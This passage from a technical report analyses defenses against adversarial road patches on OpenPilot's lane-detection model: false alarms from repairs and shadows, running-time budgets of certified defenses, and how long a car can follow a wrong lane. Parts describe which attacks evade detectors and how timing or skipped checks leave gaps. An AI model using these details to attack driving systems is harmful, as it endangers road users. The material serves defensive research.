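Detection was poor for one strong attack, untargeted I-FGSM, which aims at any wrong label. The attacked network assigned a few classes to large areas, often with low uncertainty, and a confident wrong output looks much like a clean one. Confident errors also matter most in lane centering, because OpenPilot gives confident lines more weight.

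The averages would probably also hide an attack on a lane segmentation model. Two lane lines fill less than 2% of the EON's frame, so if the entropy of every pixel on them rose by 0.5, half the full scale, the average would rise by less than 0.01. One test result is more encouraging. On one network, attacks that deleted a single class changed few labels but were still detected with AUROC values between 80 and 100. However, those attacks altered the whole image, so they may have raised uncertainty outside the deleted objects.

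The full entropy map avoids the averaging but is still noisy around edges. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that, in street scenes, the entropy of an ensemble of networks was high along ordinary object boundaries as well as on unknown objects. Lane lines are so thin that most of their pixels lie near a boundary, so a lane may have high entropy even without a patch.

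Lis and colleagues had earlier used their redrawn images to detect attacks. When an attack scrambles the labels, the redrawn street looks nothing like the photograph, and a simple comparison of edge patterns reveals the attack. On two attacks, DAG and Houdini, this outperformed the earlier method of checking whether overlapping crops of the image get consistent labels. A road patch would leave nearly all the labels correct, so the redrawn street would still match the photograph.

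Direct successors for segmentation are hard to find. *AEGIS* (2026) combines uncertainty with whether a prediction makes sense in context and how easily it changes to detect faint perturbations and attacks on an image's meaning. The context check could help detect a lane that bends where the road does not, but it would need a second source for the road's shape, because the patch is designed to corrupt the lane model's own estimate.

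## False alarms from ordinary road surfaces

The Dirty Road Patch goes unnoticed because it looks like a dusty repair, a common sight on ordinary roads. A defense that reacts to the patch's appearance will also react to some harmless repairs. Shadows, tyre marks and puddles add to the problem because they can mislead the lane model even without an attacker.

### Harmless surfaces that disturb lane software

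- Repairs and sealed cracks: new asphalt differs in shade from the road around it, and a long, thin repair can look like a lane line.
- Tyre marks: skid marks are long and dark, and they can cross the lane at an angle.
- Old markings: removed or covered paint can leave "ghost lines" where the lane used to run.
- Shadows: fences, streetlights, rails and overhead wires cast thin shadows, and the sunlit gaps between them can look like white paint.
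- Wet roads: water reflects the sun and streetlights, which hides the paint or adds bright streaks in the same white and yellow.

iMOVE Australia (2020), a transport research centre, reports on a road trial over 1,200 km. Ghost lines, cracked pavement and water on the road were among the common problems for the cameras that detected lane lines. The software could fill in short gaps and poorly defined markings. The cameras worked better at night than by day, perhaps because the sun casts no shadows then.

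Road agencies can remove some of these surfaces but not all. Wisconsin's transport department (WisDOT) advises removing unneeded markings completely to help automated vehicles, but warns that the scars left in the pavement can also be a challenge. In *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles*, Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, calls the contrast between paint and the surrounding surface critical for lane detection. A pale repair beside a white line would reduce that contrast.

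Damaged road surfaces are rare in the images that researchers use to test lane software. Zhang and colleagues compared eight earlier lane datasets and found that seven included no road damage and the eighth covered it only partially. By their count, TuSimple also lacks shadows and reflections. Xu and colleagues tested their lane-line check on TuSimple, where it rejected about 4% of true lines, so the rate could be much higher on a patched or shaded road.

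### Lane errors without an attacker

To measure the effect of such surfaces, Zhang and colleagues built the LanEvil++ benchmark in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It has 94 editable scenes and 14 types of disturbance at five levels of severity. The test set contains 50,292 images. About 36,000 show a disturbance, and the rest show the same kinds of scene without one. They trained seven lane models on 40,000 undisturbed images and compared the models' scores on the disturbed and undisturbed test images.

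Accuracy again counts the lane points within 20 pixels of the truth. The F1 score counts whole lines, and a line is considered found only if more than 85% of its points are right.

*LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the benchmark, also reports a test of one model on 1,400 photographs of real roads. The table gives each category's loss in percentage points. The simulation columns are averages over the seven models.

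| Category | Disturbances | Accuracy lost, simulation | F1 lost, simulation | Accuracy lost, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 3.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Shadow | Streetlights, fences, rails, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 | 12.8 |

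In simulation, shadows reduced accuracy the most, while reflections reduced F1 slightly more than shadows did. Road damage, which includes the repairs that the Dirty Road Patch imitates, had the smallest effect.

On average, the models lost 5.27 points of accuracy and 10.49 points of F1, but the losses varied widely with severity. At the mildest level they lost 2.51 points of accuracy, and at the most severe they lost 19.07, along with 33.89 points of F1. An equal mix of the five levels would give an average accuracy loss of at least 5.8 points, so mild images probably outnumber severe ones in the test set. Combining two kinds of disturbance increased the loss only slightly. One model lost 7.5 points under single disturbances and 8.9 under pairs.

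The larger losses on photographs are partly a matter of training, since that model had learned from TuSimple, where such surfaces are missing.

Disturbances that reduced accuracy only slightly could still make the car drive unsafely. Zhang and colleagues connected OpenPilot to the simulator and drove eight scenes, two from each category, five times each at up to 45 mph. The car started 5 to 10 m before the disturbance. They counted how often it strayed more than 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds, the limit Sato and colleagues used for a narrow local road. With road damage, the mildest category in the table, this happened in 92.31% of frames. In a scene with tyre marks, the car hit a wall.

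They give no matching OpenPilot figure for the undisturbed scenes, so some of that drift may come from running OpenPilot in a simulator. For LMDrive, a driving model that also takes instructions in words, they report figures of 77.5% with disturbances and 11.25% without. They also ran a small robot car on a model road at 0.2 m per second. It completed 32 of 40 runs on the plain road but only 9 of 40 with shadows or textured patches.

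Apollo, Baidu's driving software, reacted differently in the 2024 tests, stopping the car in six of eight scenes. Stopping keeps the car from drifting out of its lane, but to a passenger it is the same as a false alarm.

Defenses against attacks can make these errors worse. In the 2024 tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the disturbed images by 1.45 points compared with ordinary training, although *Securing the Lane* had found it effective against patches. A method that Zhang and colleagues aimed at the disturbances raised accuracy by 4.23 points on average. It finds regions where a model's attention does not match the labelled lanes, cuts them out and pastes them into other training images.

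### Pixel, line and frame rates

These experiments measured lane errors, not how often a patch defense would raise an alarm. A defense's false alarm rate can be the share of attack-free pixels, lines or frames that it flags. Only the per-frame rate translates directly into how often alarms would occur while driving.

A lane model that runs 20 times a second processes 72,000 frames an hour. The table multiplies that number by several per-frame false-alarm rates. The first two rates come from ImageNet photographs, so the rates for road scenes could be quite different.

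| False alarm rate (frames) | Where the rate comes from | Flagged frames per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6% | HiCert on photographs | about 35,000 | 0.1 s |
| 16% | Single-mask check on photographs | 11,520 | 0.3 s |
| 5% | Setting in the uncertainty tests by Maag and colleagues | 3,600 | 1 s |
| 1% | Example | 720 | 5 s |
| 0.01% | Example | 7.2 | 8 min |
| 0.0000014% | Example | 0.001 | 1,000 h |

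At 20 frames per second, limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 hours requires a rate of about 1.4 per 100 million frames. For someone who drives an hour a day, that is one false alarm in just under three years.

If a check rejects 4% of true lane lines and each frame contains two, it flags between 4% and 8% of frames, depending on how often both lines are rejected together. At 20 frames per second, that is 2,880 to 5,760 frames an hour.

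A pixel rate is little help in estimating how many frames raise false alarms unless the designer also states how many flagged pixels trigger an alarm. For example, SAFe's average of about 320 falsely flagged pixels per frame could be about 320 scattered pixels in every frame, or one blob of 32,000 pixels in every hundredth frame. A rule that ignores small blobs would flag no frames in the first case and 1% of them in the second. For certified segmentation, which flags about a fifth of correctly labelled pixels, such a rule would have to ignore very large areas.

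Most published tests are also far too short to support a claim about hours of driving. The 2,782 TuSimple images in the test by Xu and colleagues would make up 139 seconds of video. Even if a defense raised no false alarms on that many independent frames, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.11%, or 78 frames an hour. To support a claim of less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the tester would need about 3,000 hours of clean driving without an alarm.

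### Certified detectors and learned ones

A learned patch detector relies on appearance, so it can raise false alarms on repairs, tar seams and shadows. Engineers can add such surfaces to the training images and label them harmless. But the Dirty Road Patch imitates a repair, so a detector trained to ignore repairs may also ignore the patch.

A certified detector compares lane estimates made with and without masks, so a strange-looking road repair causes no alarm if the estimates agree. Most of its false alarms occur where the model needs the masked part of the road to estimate the lane, such as at a bend behind the mask or on a stretch where only one dash of paint is visible.

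Ordinary road surfaces can trigger a certified detector when they cause lane detection errors. For example, if a shadow bends the detected lane and one mask covers the whole shadow, the model finds the correct lane in the masked image. This result disagrees with the one from the original image, which triggers the alarm. By the usual definition this is a false alarm because nobody attacked the car, but the warning is still useful to the driver because the detected lane was wrong.

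### Several flagged frames in a row

A detector can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after it flags several consecutive frames. If it flags 1% of clean frames and its errors are independent from frame to frame, it will flag four clean frames in a row about once every 1,400 hours. Waiting for the fourth frame delays the alarm by only 0.15 seconds.

On a real road the frames are not independent. A repair that the detector first flags at 40 m stays in the EON dashcam's view until it is 2.5 m away. At 45 mph that takes 1.9 seconds, or 37 frames, and the repair looks much the same in each. The shadow of a roadside fence can stay in view far longer.

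A simple model shows the effect. Let p be the share of clean frames that the detector flags, r the chance that a flagged frame is followed by another, and k the number of consecutive flagged frames that the alarm requires. Every run of flagged frames ends once, so there are 72,000·p·(1 − r) runs an hour. A share r^(k−1) of them last at least k frames. The number of alarms per hour is therefore

72,000 · p · (1 − r) · r^(k−1).

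If frames are independent, r equals p. An average run of 37 frames means r is about 0.973. The table uses p = 1% throughout.

| Flagged frames required in a row | Independent frames | Runs of 10 frames on average | Runs of 37 frames on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 713 | 72 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 52 | 18 |
| 10 | practically none | 28 | 15 |
| 18 | practically none | 12 | 12 |

When one road repair causes dozens of flagged frames in a row, there are fewer separate alarms, but waiting for several consecutive flagged frames before raising an alarm removes very few of them. With runs of 37 frames, a rule that waits for 18 still leaves 12 alarms an hour, and a typical successful attack by Sato and colleagues lasts about 18 frames.

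Waiting for several flagged frames in a row also delays the response to a real patch. If a detector has an independent 90% chance of flagging each attacked frame, it needs about 5 frames on average to flag four in a row, but about 19 to flag ten in a row. After 19 frames, the car would often have left its lane.

A four-frame rule also weakens a certified detector's guarantee, because the proof covers each frame separately. An attacker who changes the lane in three frames and leaves the fourth alone never triggers the alarm. Timing a printed patch that precisely would be difficult, but the proof no longer rules out such an attack.

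### Rare attacks and common repairs

Even a detector with low error rates can produce alarms that are almost all false, because attacks are so much rarer than repairs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a car passes one repair per kilometre and one road patch per 10 million kilometres. Let a detector flag 99% of patches and 1% of repairs. The probability that an alarm comes from a patch is

(patches per km × 0.99) / (patches per km × 0.99 + repairs per km × 0.01),

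which is about 1 in 100,000. A car that covers 15,000 km a year would raise 150 false alarms a year and meet a real patch about once in 670 years.

Catching the last 1% of patches would barely change this figure, so the detector needs a lower false alarm rate. If it flagged one repair in a million, about 9% of its alarms would be real, and at one in 10 million, about half would be. Even if the invented frequencies are wrong by a factor of 100, a 1% false alarm rate is still unacceptable.

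A larger share of alarms is justified if the alarm is meant to report a wrong lane instead of an attack. Suppose one repair in 200 bends the detected lane enough to matter, and a certified detector flags all of those but also 1% of the others. About one alarm in three would then be justified. To judge such a detector, it is therefore important to know how often repairs mislead a lane model on real roads. The simulated scenes in LanEvil++ can't be used to estimate this because they were chosen to contain disturbances.

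### How drivers deal with unneeded interventions

Complaints about cars that brake for no reason give some idea of how drivers respond to false alarms. The largest set comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which spent more than four years investigating "phantom braking" in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Its *ODI Resume* (2026), the summary that closed the case in June, lists about 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars, or one for every 27 cars.

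The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on fast roads, with nothing ahead. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found no collisions, and the cars stayed in their lanes. After software updates in early 2022, reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

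NHTSA (2024) linked 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents to possible needless emergency braking in Honda CR-V and Accord cars. For a separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 475 reports, three alleging a crash, among about 295,000 vehicles. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal.

Few of these complaints identify a road surface as the cause. In an unverified report copied by VehicleFlaws as *NHTSA Complaint #11676490*, the owner of a 2024 Honda Prologue says the car braked three times for patched pavement cracks while reversing out of a parking space.

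Unneeded steering is harder to ignore than unneeded braking if the driver struggles to override it. In September 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into lane keeping in the VinFast VF 8 after 14 owners reported trouble with lane detection, wrong steering inputs and difficulty overriding them. VinFast recalled all 6,314 cars the following year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V559* (2025) attributes the problems to the tuning of the steering forces rather than the road surface, and the software update makes the system easier to override.

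A false lane alarm that returns the steering to the driver should do less harm than false braking, because it is less abrupt. The danger is that drivers who get a false alarm at every road repair could learn to switch lane centering straight back on, much as Tesla drivers learned to override false braking with the accelerator. If they did this at a real adversarial patch, the lane model would be steering again while the patch was still in view.

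Even a very low false alarm rate would be noticeable to a carmaker with a large fleet. If each of the 695,000 Teslas drove for an hour a day, one false alarm per 1,000 hours would produce about 700 false alarms a day.

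## Running time on a vehicle computer

OpenPilot's lane model receives a new frame every 50 milliseconds. A defense has to finish within the same 50 ms on the same computer, or it will deliver late results or skip frames. Many certified defenses run a network dozens or hundreds of times per image, and the published running times are for classifiers on desktop graphics cards.

### A budget of 50 ms

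Lane benchmarks set a looser limit. The TuSimple challenge allows 200 ms per frame, which Sato and Chen list among the gaps between benchmarks and real driving. A lane model can meet that limit and still take the time of four camera frames before any defense starts.

A car can drive much worse once results are delayed past a certain point. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of networks that drive directly from camera images, with artificial delay added. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the networks completed 92% to 100% of their routes. At 150 ms, collisions increased sharply, and at 200 ms the networks completed at most 8% of their routes.

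This limit is strictest for certified recovery, because the car can't steer by the recovered lane until the defense has finished. A detector can run alongside the lane model, so the car can use the ordinary lane output immediately and only the alarm is delayed.

OpenPilot's current device, the comma four, has little computing power to spare. It uses a Snapdragon 845 MAX, a phone processor with extra cooling to keep it from slowing down when hot, according to RoboHorizon's *Comma Four Shrinks ADAS Hardware, Keeps $999 Price* (2025). Comma.ai also sells a dock that connects a desktop graphics card to the device. The dock raises the power available for computing from about 10 W to about 100 W, according to Open Source For You's *Comma.ai Launches Chestnut eGPU Dock*. Much of the extra capacity goes to larger driving models, since the first one for the dock needs about 100 times as many operations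 as the latest model on the device.

*TriDrive* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves OpenPilot on the comma four and uses an external graphics card with 8 GB of memory to run networks that forecast what the driver and the car will do next. The card finishes each job before it starts the next, so a slow job can block an urgent one. Two large video models took more than 3 seconds per clip and held up other work on the card, so the researchers trained one small network to imitate both. If the inputs are out of date, OpenPilot's own driver monitor takes over the warnings. A lane defense on shared hardware would need a similar rule for late results.

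### What each defense adds

Suppose one run of the lane model takes 10 ms, every other full-sized network takes as long, and the computer does the runs one after another. The lane model then leaves 40 ms of each frame, enough for four more runs. The table counts all runs for one frame, including the lane model's ordinary run where the defense uses it. The 3 ms for the line check comes from the test by Xu and colleagues.

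| Defense | What it offers | Runs per frame | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on each lane line | Tested alarm | 1, plus a tiny network | 13 ms |
| Patch or anomaly detector | Tested alarm | 2 | 20 ms |
| Patch detector that repaints the patch | Tested repair | 3 | 30 ms |
| Agreement bound, 3 masks | Certified detection | 4 | 40 ms |
| Demasked Smoothing, 3 masks | Certified detection | 7 | 70 ms |
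| Median of nine bands | Certified recovery within a margin | 9 | 90 ms |
| Demasked Smoothing, 5 copies | Certified recovery | 10 | 100 ms |
| Single-mask check, 36 masks | Certified detection | 37 | 370 ms |
| Demasked Smoothing, 33 copies for eight strips | Certified recovery | 66 | 660 ms |
| Double masking, typical clean image | Certified recovery | about 68 | 680 ms |
| Double masking, worst case | Certified recovery | 666 | 6.7 s |
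| MRCert, all combinations of four masks | Recovery with a certificate for the attacked frame | 66,711 | 11 min |

Some of these times are optimistic. Demasked Smoothing must inpaint every masked copy, and a good inpainting model probably takes longer than 10 ms. Patch detectors that rely on a language model and an image generator, such as SATED, probably do too.

The figure of 68 runs for double masking comes from *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which reports 1,205 billion operations per ImageNet picture for PatchCleanser and 17.6 billion for one run of the underlying network. The average is far below 666 runs because most clean pictures need few or no second masks.

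Designers have to plan for the worst-case running time in a car, because an attacker can design a patch that makes many masked predictions disagree. The defense may therefore be slowest on the frames under attack. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant of PatchCleanser whose worst-case running time grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but it is less accurate on images without a patch.

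PatchCleanser took 461 ms per image on an RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card, while the undefended network took 7.5 ms. In the earlier PatchCleanser tests, the best setting took 672 ms, and a faster one with fewer masks took 79 ms but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. Checking certificates takes longer. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one RTX 3090 to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with MRCert, or 2.4 seconds per image.

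Current automotive chips are much more powerful than a phone processor. NVIDIA rates its Drive Orin chip at 254 trillion operations a second and its successor, Thor, at about four times as much. PatchCleanser needs 1,205 billion multiply-and-add steps per frame. Chip ratings count each step as two operations, so 20 frames a second would take about 48 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of Orin's rating. However, the A4000 reached only about a quarter of its own rated speed in the PatchCURE test. At the same efficiency, PatchCleanser would use about 70% of an Orin's capacity.

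That estimate is for 224 by 224 pixel images. OpenPilot's 512 by 256 input has 2.6 times as many pixels, which would raise the load well beyond the capacity of one Orin, even without the rest of the driving software.

### Running part of the network once

PatchCURE saves time by masking inside the network instead of masking the picture:

1. The designer splits the network at one of its layers.
2. The first part runs once on the whole picture.
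3. Masks hide parts of its output, and the second part runs once for each masked version.
4. The double-masking rules choose the label as before.

This fails with an ordinary vision transformer because each internal value depends on the whole picture. A patch anywhere could then corrupt all of them, and no mask could remove its influence. PatchCURE therefore restricts the first part so that each value depends only on a limited area, its receptive field. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive fields are r pixels wide and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, the patch can corrupt at most

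⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

values side by side. For example, one version divides a picture 224 pixels wide into seven columns of 32 pixels. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most two columns, so masking two neighbouring columns of the output is enough to remove it.

The designer can choose how many of the network's 12 layers to run only once. The table gives the results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image.

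| Defense | Layers that run once | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.7% | 0% | 7.5 ms |
| PatchCURE, columns | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 10.3 ms |
| PatchCURE, columns | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 21.1 ms |
| PatchCURE, columns | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 32.4 ms |
| PatchCURE, columns | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 54.3 ms |
| PatchCURE, small squares | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 433 ms |
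| PatchCleanser | 0 | 82.5% | 61.1% | 461 ms |

The fastest version adds less than 3 ms to the undefended network's running time but loses about five points of clean accuracy, because the restricted layers process less of the image at once. Its certified accuracy is also 17 points lower than PatchCleanser's.

PatchCURE also makes certified detection about 80 times faster, and detection suits road patches better than recovery does. Its fastest version with the single-mask check processed 197 images a second and certified 64.7% of them. The same kind of check with masks applied directly to the image certified 74.3% but processed only 2.5 images a second.

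These results come from classifiers running on one A4000 GPU. Xiang and colleagues say their setup suits cloud computing better than cars, and they leave embedded devices to future work.

Nobody appears to have built a lane model this way, and the size of a road patch would limit the benefit. At 7 m, the Dirty Road Patch is wider than OpenPilot's model input, so it would touch every column. Dividing the input's 256 rows into eight bands of 32 works slightly better, but by the formula the patch, at 133 rows high, can still corrupt six of them. A 1 m square patch, about 20 rows high, can corrupt only two, so the model would have a reasonable chance of finding the lane in the other six.

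### One round of masks

CertMask instead keeps the masks on the picture and drops the second round. Lyu and colleagues place the masks so that each possible patch position is hidden by at least k of them. If all the predictions agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly k times if there is one, and the majority label otherwise.

The number of masks depends on how much wider a mask is than the patch. For a square picture L pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide, masks M pixels wide and k = m·n, Lyu and colleagues give the number of masks as

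⌈m·L/(M − p)⌉ · ⌈n·L/(M − p)⌉.

Their main experiment used k = 3 × 2 = 6, 224-pixel-wide images, a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks. The formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 predictions PatchCleanser needs in the worst case. At the example speed of 10 ms per prediction, that would take almost 12 seconds per frame.

CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But CertMask needs many small masks to reach its high certified accuracy, so it saves no time at these settings. Masks 120 pixels wide would reduce the number of masks to about 50, but certified accuracy fell from 76% with 40-pixel masks to 62% with 120-pixel ones. Lyu and colleagues used A6000 graphics cards and report no running times.

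The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the paper's theorems establish how many masks hide a patch but don't prove that the voting rule then returns the right label. Suppose that six of the 1,176 masks hide the patch completely and a seventh hides most of it, which is enough to disarm it. The right label then appears seven times. If the other 1,169 masked copies all give the same wrong label, no label appears exactly six times, and CertMask returns the wrong one.

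One round of masks does support certified detection, but PatchCleanser's set of 36 larger masks is already enough for that.

### Batches and skipped frames

A graphics card processes images faster in batches. In the PatchCURE tests, the undefended network handled 113 images per second one at a time and 200 per second in batches of 32. If batching sped up the single-mask check by the same factor, its 37 runs would take about 210 ms instead of 370 ms. PatchCleanser gained almost nothing from larger batches of images, probably because it already processes many masked copies at once.

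Batching the masked copies of a single frame does not change the proof or add waiting time. Batching successive frames is a bad idea in a car, because the first of four frames would wait 150 ms for the last before any computing starts.

For video, Xiang and colleagues suggest defending only some frames. Suppose the single-mask check takes 370 ms and therefore runs on every eighth frame. If a patch first bends the detected lane just after a checked frame, the next check starts 350 ms later and takes 370 ms, so the alarm comes after 720 ms. A typical successful Dirty Road Patch attack takes about 900 ms. With double masking at 680 ms per frame, the result could come 1.3 seconds after the lane first bends, which is too late.

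The guarantee then applies only to the checked frames. An attack that lasts 18 frames includes at least two of them, but the patch grows quickly in the image, and by the second checked frame it may be too large for any useful mask to cover.

A slow certificate could be more useful as a reference for a fast lane model. Because the lane doesn't move, the software could take the lane from the last frame that passed the check, correct it for the car's motion, and compare it with the fast model's output in every new frame. At 45 mph the reference would come from at most about 15 m back, so if it originally reached 40 m ahead, it would still cover the next 25 m of road. A sudden bend in the detected lane would then raise an alarm immediately, and the guarantee would extend to the frames between checks, apart from errors in measuring the car's motion. This would work only if a frame passed the check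 before the patch took effect, and nobody appears to have tested it.

The defense could also spread the masks over several frames. Lyu and colleagues suggest this for their simplest mask layout, which repeats the same masks k times. Repeating a mask on the same frame would only produce the same result.

With three masks, applying only one per frame would cut the agreement bound from four runs per frame to two. The guarantee would hold only in frames where the current mask hides the patch, which could delay an alarm by two frames. The masks would also have to follow the road as it moves down the image, or the patch might never lie under the mask in use. With 36 masks, a full cycle would take 1.8 seconds, twice as long as a typical successful attack.

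## How long a car can follow a wrong lane

Certificates and alarms concern the lane the software detects in a single frame. Staying between the lines also depends on how long an error lasts and how quickly the steering responds. An engineer can use a simple model of sideways motion to calculate how large a lane error the car can tolerate, and for how many frames.

### Offset, heading and steering

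Let y be the car's distance from the lane centre, θ the angle between its heading and the lane, φ the angle of the front wheels, v the speed and L the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. On a straight road, and for small angles in radians,

dy/dt = v·θ and dθ/dt = v·φ/L.

Steering changes a car's heading, which changes its offset in the lane. The sideways acceleration is v²·φ/L, where v is the car's speed, φ is the angle of its front wheels in radians, and L is its wheelbase. At 45 mph, a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase has to turn its front wheels only a little over 1° to accelerate sideways at 3 m/s².

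A constant lane error shifts the car by the same amount. If the detected lane centre lies b metres to the left of the true one, the controller steers left until the car is on the detected centre, then drives parallel to the lane. The car stays in a highway lane if b is below 0.735 m, and in a narrow local lane if b is below 0.285 m. The agreement bound δ + ε limits b, so with the 0.3 m bound from the earlier example, an undetected attacker can't push the car out of a highway lane but can push it just over the line on a narrow local road.

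An error that changes over time can push the car farther off centre than a constant one, because steering can overshoot. For example, a controller with a damping ratio of 0.5 in the standard second-order model overshoots a sudden change in lane position by 16%. An attacker who keeps the error within b, but flips it from side to side at the worst moments, can then move the car up to 1.39·b off centre. On a highway, b would have to stay below 0.53 m. A printed patch gives the attacker little control over this timing, but a proof has to allow for it.

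### Frames without a guarantee

A certificate can lapse for a stretch of road, for example because the patch has grown too large in the image. The lane model could then output anything, and in the worst case the car accelerates sideways as hard as its limits allow. The limit assumed here is 3 m/s², about a third of the acceleration of gravity, and doesn't come from the study by Sato and colleagues. A car that starts in the lane centre, parallel to the lane, moves a distance s sideways in √(2s/a) seconds at acceleration a. It reaches the lane line in 0.70 s (14 frames) in a highway lane and in 0.44 s (under nine frames) in a narrow local lane.

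Those times ignore the time the steering takes to build up. Sato and colleagues' limit of 0.3 mm per attacked frame at 45 mph corresponds to a sideways acceleration of about 0.24 m/s². If every further frame adds the same amount, the car needs about 0.6 s to reach 3 m/s².

The ramp-up also delays the car's recovery once the lane output is correct again, because the wheels are still turned and the car is still moving sideways. The last column of the table shows how long the output can be wrong if the controller then steers back as fast as it can.

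| Distance to the line | Time to reach it, 3 m/s² at once | Time to reach it, with ramp-up at 45 mph | Longest wrong stretch before recovery fails, with ramp-up at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.735 m (highway) | 0.70 s, 14 frames | 0.99 s, 20 frames | 0.43 s, 8 frames |
| 0.285 m (local road) | 0.44 s, under 9 frames | 0.71 s, 14 frames | 0.31 s, 6 frames |

The ramped-up highway time is close to the 0.9 s that successful Dirty Road Patch attacks took on average. On a slow local road the car has more time than the table shows, because the same steering movement produces less sideways acceleration at lower speed. A car already off centre has less time. If a tolerated error has moved it 0.3 m, it has 0.435 m left on a highway and covers that in 0.54 s at a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s².

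A car barely drifts if a defense loses its certificate for only a frame or two. Suppose a defense could certify the detected lane against patches covering up to 2.4% of the image. At 45 mph, a 1 m square patch exceeds that size for only one or two frames, and the car would drift less than 1 cm even if the lane output were as wrong as possible in those frames. The Dirty Road Patch, however, exceeds 2.4% of OpenPilot's model input from 27 m away until the car has almost driven across it. That takes more than 50 frames, and the car can recover from at most eight.

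Slow alarms also fail this test. A single-mask check that runs on every eighth frame can raise its alarm 0.72 s after the detected lane first bends, which is too late to steer the car back before it leaves a highway lane.

### Proofs about a car with a camera

Closed-loop verification proves properties of the whole cycle of sensing, steering and moving. A verification tool can compute a reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in after each step, and check that it excludes unsafe states. It can instead look for an invariant set, a group of safe states that the car never leaves once inside. Both calculations need a mathematical description of every part of the cycle. The camera is the difficult part to describe because no equation turns a car's position on a real street into an image.

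Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, avoided describing the image at all. They replaced the camera and the lane network with a set of possible measurements. Their lane keeper measures the cart's distance from the lane centre and its heading difference, using LaneNet, the same type of lane model that Xu and colleagues used to test their lane-line check. For each small region of positions and headings, Hsieh and colleagues assumed that the measurement falls inside a disc:

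1. They fitted the centre of the disc to at least 300 simulated camera images per region by linear regression, which captures LaneNet's usual bias there.
2. An optimizer found the largest radius at which no measurement in the disc could make the cart's tracking error grow in the next step.

If every measurement falls inside its disc, the cart stays in its lane. CBMC, a program-checking tool, confirmed this for the code of the steering law and the vehicle model. But Hsieh and colleagues could only measure how often LaneNet meets the condition. With the smallest regions, more than 90% of measurements fell inside the disc in several regions, but few did where the cart was already well centred. The tracking error there is almost zero and nearly any measurement error increases it, so the disc shrinks to almost nothing.

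The vehicle was a Polaris GEM e2 electric cart, simulated in Gazebo at 2.8 m/s on straight roads by day and at dawn. A second case study used a farm robot driving between rows of corn. The images contained no attacks, so the centres of the discs reflect LaneNet's ordinary mistakes. The steering law can safely handle any measurement inside the disc, even under attack, but a patch could push the measurement outside it.

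Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a similar set while the car drives. Their software estimates the set of true states that could have produced the current measurement and steers for the riskiest of them. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller, using LaneNet to find the lane and another network to find the car ahead. With perfect measurements, all 54 runs were safe. With the networks, 45 were unsafe, and the correction made 33 of those safe while adding 2.8% to the driving time on average.

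The guarantee requires the set to contain the true state every time. It did for 91.2% of test data, and Miao and colleagues traced all 12 remaining failures to states outside the set. A patch would exploit this weakness. The software used about 5,000 pairs of states and measurements to learn which states usually go with each measurement. If a patch makes a straight lane appear to bend left, the measurement looks like one from an ordinary left bend, so the set would contain states from ordinary left bends and could omit the true state.

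A closed-loop analysis can use the rates of perception errors instead of a set of possible errors. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The researchers counted how often the network confused one position or heading with another on 11,108 images, and used these rates to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The network misread a correct heading as a particular wrong one in 30% of images. The model draws each error independently, so ten such misreadings in a row have a probability of about one in 150,000, but a patch that stays in view could cause the same misreading every time. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a fixed distribution of images, which an attacker changes.

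The system also has a run-time check on the network, which 82.1% of the images passed. It takes another image after a failed check and aborts after several failures in a row.

### Models that generate the image

Other researchers keep the image in the calculation but replace the camera with a formula or network that generates the image from the vehicle's state.

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) writes the pinhole camera equations for the two edge lines of a runway as a small neural network with hand-set weights. It joins this network to the one that controls a landing aircraft, so that existing tools can verify both together. The camera model is exact for a black-and-white image that contains only the two lines, so it can't represent a patch.

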